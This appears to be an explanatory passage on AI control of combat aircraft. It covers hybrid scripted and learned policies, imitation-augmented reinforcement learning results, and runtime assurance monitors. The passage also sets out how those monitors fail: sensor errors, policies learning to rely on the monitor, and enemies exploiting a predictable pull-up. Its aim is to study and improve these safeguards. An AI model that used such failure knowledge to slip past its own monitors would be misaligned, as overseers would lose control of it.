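Engineers could keep most of the example missile-evasion tree and replace only the choices in branch 2 with a learned evasion policy. The ground check would stay at the top and would still provably override the missile branches, because the proof depends only on the order of the branches. If the network controlled only the flying and the decoys, the rule against firing without authorisation would hold too. Lockheed's Have Remy agents had roughly this role, since each was trained only in missile evasion.

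The written layer remains a weak point. If the warning receiver misses an infrared missile, the tree never calls the evasion policy, however good it is. A written rule may also call the policy in a position that its training did not cover.

In the reverse arrangement, engineers write the manoeuvres and a learned selector chooses among them. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) describes two projects, by Fan and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues, in which policies learned to choose from seven predefined manoeuvres. Toubman's dynamic scripting similarly learned to choose among hand-written rules. Engineers can test each manoeuvre separately, and an investigator can read the log as a list of choices. A short list of distinct choices also suits behaviour cloning. However, the jet can't do anything outside its library, which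 may be an advantage or a loss. For example, it would never have found the pushed left turn that surprised the Have Remy crew.

Both layers can be learned, as they were in Lockheed's AlphaDogfight agent. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained a fight policy and an escape policy for each of two aircraft types, then trained a commander to choose between them. They argue that analysing the layers separately makes the behaviour easier to explain. Because the commander's orders are simple, an air force could in principle replace the commander with a written rule or with the pilot of a crewed fighter. The simulation keeps every aircraft at one height and gives them perfect information, so it is a poor guide to how well such a team would fight in real combat.

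### Imitation and reward in one policy

Imitation can give reinforcement learning a better start than random movements. Li and colleagues' simulated jet had to chase an opponent, keep it in range and within 15 degrees of its direction of flight for five seconds, and then hit it with its only missile. A beginner that moves at random will almost never complete all three stages. The training therefore minimises a mixture of two losses:

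L = (1 − λ)L(reward) + αλL(imitation).

The first falls as the expected reward rises. The second is the squared difference from the expert's action, as in behaviour cloning, and α is a constant that balances their sizes. The weight λ therefore has a different role here than in Guardrails. Li and colleagues tried two ways of setting it. In one, λ starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.0002 a round, reaching zero after 2,500 rounds. In the other, the policy imitates the expert only where the critic network estimates a higher return for the expert's action than for the policy's own.

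The second version did slightly better. The table gives the share of fights that ended in a missile hit, averaging the best results from four training runs:

| Policy | Opponent flying straight | Weaving | Circling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation and reward | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Same reinforcement learning method without imitation | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Soft actor-critic, without imitation | 99% | 98.5% | 76% |
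| Behaviour cloning | 100% | 73% | 65% |
| The expert | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that imitation can make an otherwise failing method work on this task. Imitation isn't always necessary, since soft actor-critic, the method behind Lockheed's agent, did nearly as well without it against two of the three opponents, none of which shot back. Learning compares less well with the "expert" in the last row, a script that flew towards the opponent, fired when it had a lock and never missed. The combined policy earned more reward than the script against the first two opponents but less against the circling one.

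The study can't show whether a human style of flying survives the second kind of training, because the 20 recorded fights came from the script. It may not, since nothing rewards the policy for resembling its teacher once λ reaches zero. In the other version, imitation stops wherever the critic rates another action higher, so a habit that earns no points, such as leaving a teammate extra room, could disappear. Aurora's AlphaDogfight agent also went through both stages, but its third place doesn't show whether style survives either.

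The second network that Sever and colleagues added to their clone may preserve more of the pilot's style, because it only corrects the clone's outputs. Engineers could limit the size of those corrections or permanently penalise departures from the clone. To test the result, they could ask instructors to rate flights from before and after the second stage without telling them which were which.

### Commands that break no limit

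A monitor can check height, speed or separation because each is a number with a clear limit. An aircraft may abandon its leader, chase a decoy or waste a missile without breaking any of these limits, and no simple number distinguishes a brave attack from a foolish one.

One reply is to check commands against the rest of the mission. The *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests whether a high-level command would still let a vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A fighter could do the same with fuel. Suppose a jet 150 miles from base has 3,000 pounds of fuel, burns 10 pounds a mile and must land with 500. It needs 1,500 pounds to get home, which leaves 1,000 to spare. Each extra mile away from base burns 20 pounds, there and back, so the monitor could refuse any chase that takes the jet more than 50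 miles farther out.

This would catch some bad decisions, but a 40-mile chase could still be a trap. A rule about enemy missiles also depends on what its writers knew. A monitor that kept the jet 150 kilometres from enemy fighters would have let it fly within reach of the longer-range missile in the earlier example. For most tactical choices, the remaining safeguards are the directing pilot and the quality of the policy.

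### False readings

If the altimeter reads 300 feet too high, the monitor set to switch at 7,100 feet will switch at a true height of 6,800, and the jet will sink to 4,700 before it levels off. Engineers can add the largest likely error to the switching height, but the monitor will then intervene earlier. They can also compare independent sensors and reject impossible readings.

The F-16's ground collision system has checks of this kind, and it won't start a recovery if a system it relies on has failed. Without these checks, a failed navigation unit might make the jet roll upside down and pull towards the ground. Not starting a recovery is sensible when there is an alert pilot on board, but an uncrewed jet would be left with only its unverified policy. Its designers need a second backup for that case, such as a gentle climb that requires fewer sensors.

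A minimum separation is harder to enforce than a minimum height, because the monitor needs the other aircraft's position, and an enemy won't share it.

### Manoeuvres cut short

A monitor can prohibit the very behaviour that makes a learned policy effective. Take Falco's head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials, and suppose a monitor had enforced the 500-foot separation from the Air Force's training rules. Two jets closing head-on at 1,200 miles an hour approach each other at 1,760 feet a second. If one moves aside with an acceleration of 5 g, or 161 feet per second squared, the time it needs is

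t = √(2 × 500/161) ≈ 2.5 seconds.

The monitor would have to act when the jets were about 4,400 feet apart, even ignoring delays. That is beyond the 3,000-foot range of the contest's guns, so Falco would never have fired on such an approach.

Defenders of monitors can reply that the limits can differ between training and war. The F-16's ground collision system already has a normal mode and a "min" mode, which has smaller safety margins for low flying. A commander could reduce the separation limit in the same way and accept more collisions. A monitor also doesn't have to interfere with the learned policy. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) proves that, under its design, a policy can appear to have full control as long as it and the backup both perform well. In one simulation of the design, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet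 apart. But those aircraft were all trying to avoid each other, whereas in a dogfight it is often an advantage to fly close to a limit.

### Faults where the parts meet

A policy that trains with a monitor may learn to rely on it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. The table shows success rates for one combination of learning method and monitor:

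| Task and training | Monitor on | Monitor off |
|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions, penalty for each intervention | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions, penalty for each intervention | 89% | 92% |

Even in a jet that always carries its monitor, dependence is dangerous if the monitor shuts down when a sensor fails, because the policy then has to cope with the failure without the monitor's help. Penalising interventions made dependence less likely, though the second row shows that it didn't always prevent it. The most consistently effective approach was to train without a monitor and penalise broken limits, which engineers can do in a simulator, where crashes are harmless.

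In contrast, *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that a simulated quadrotor's deviation roughly tripled when researchers disabled the monitor and the penalty that went with it. Neither study used a fighter, so engineers would have to try both approaches. Whichever they choose, they also need to train the policy to resume control after a recovery, because the monitor may return the jet in a position that the policy would never have reached by itself.

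Protecting one quantity can also put another at risk. During some of the Guardrails flights, the X-62A lost speed rapidly. The limits covered height, load and position but not speed. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the angle of the nose and the angle of the airflow over the wings, but each new limit can conflict with the others. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a monitor adds components that can fail and gives hackers more to attack.

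An enemy could exploit the monitor without hacking it. A pilot who knew the jet's altitude floor could chase it down to 7,100 feet and wait for the pull-up, which would always look the same. Designers could make the escape harder to predict by giving the monitor several backup manoeuvres and letting it use whichever remains possible longest, but engineers would have to verify every manoeuvre. The F-16's system for avoiding other aircraft already considers nine.
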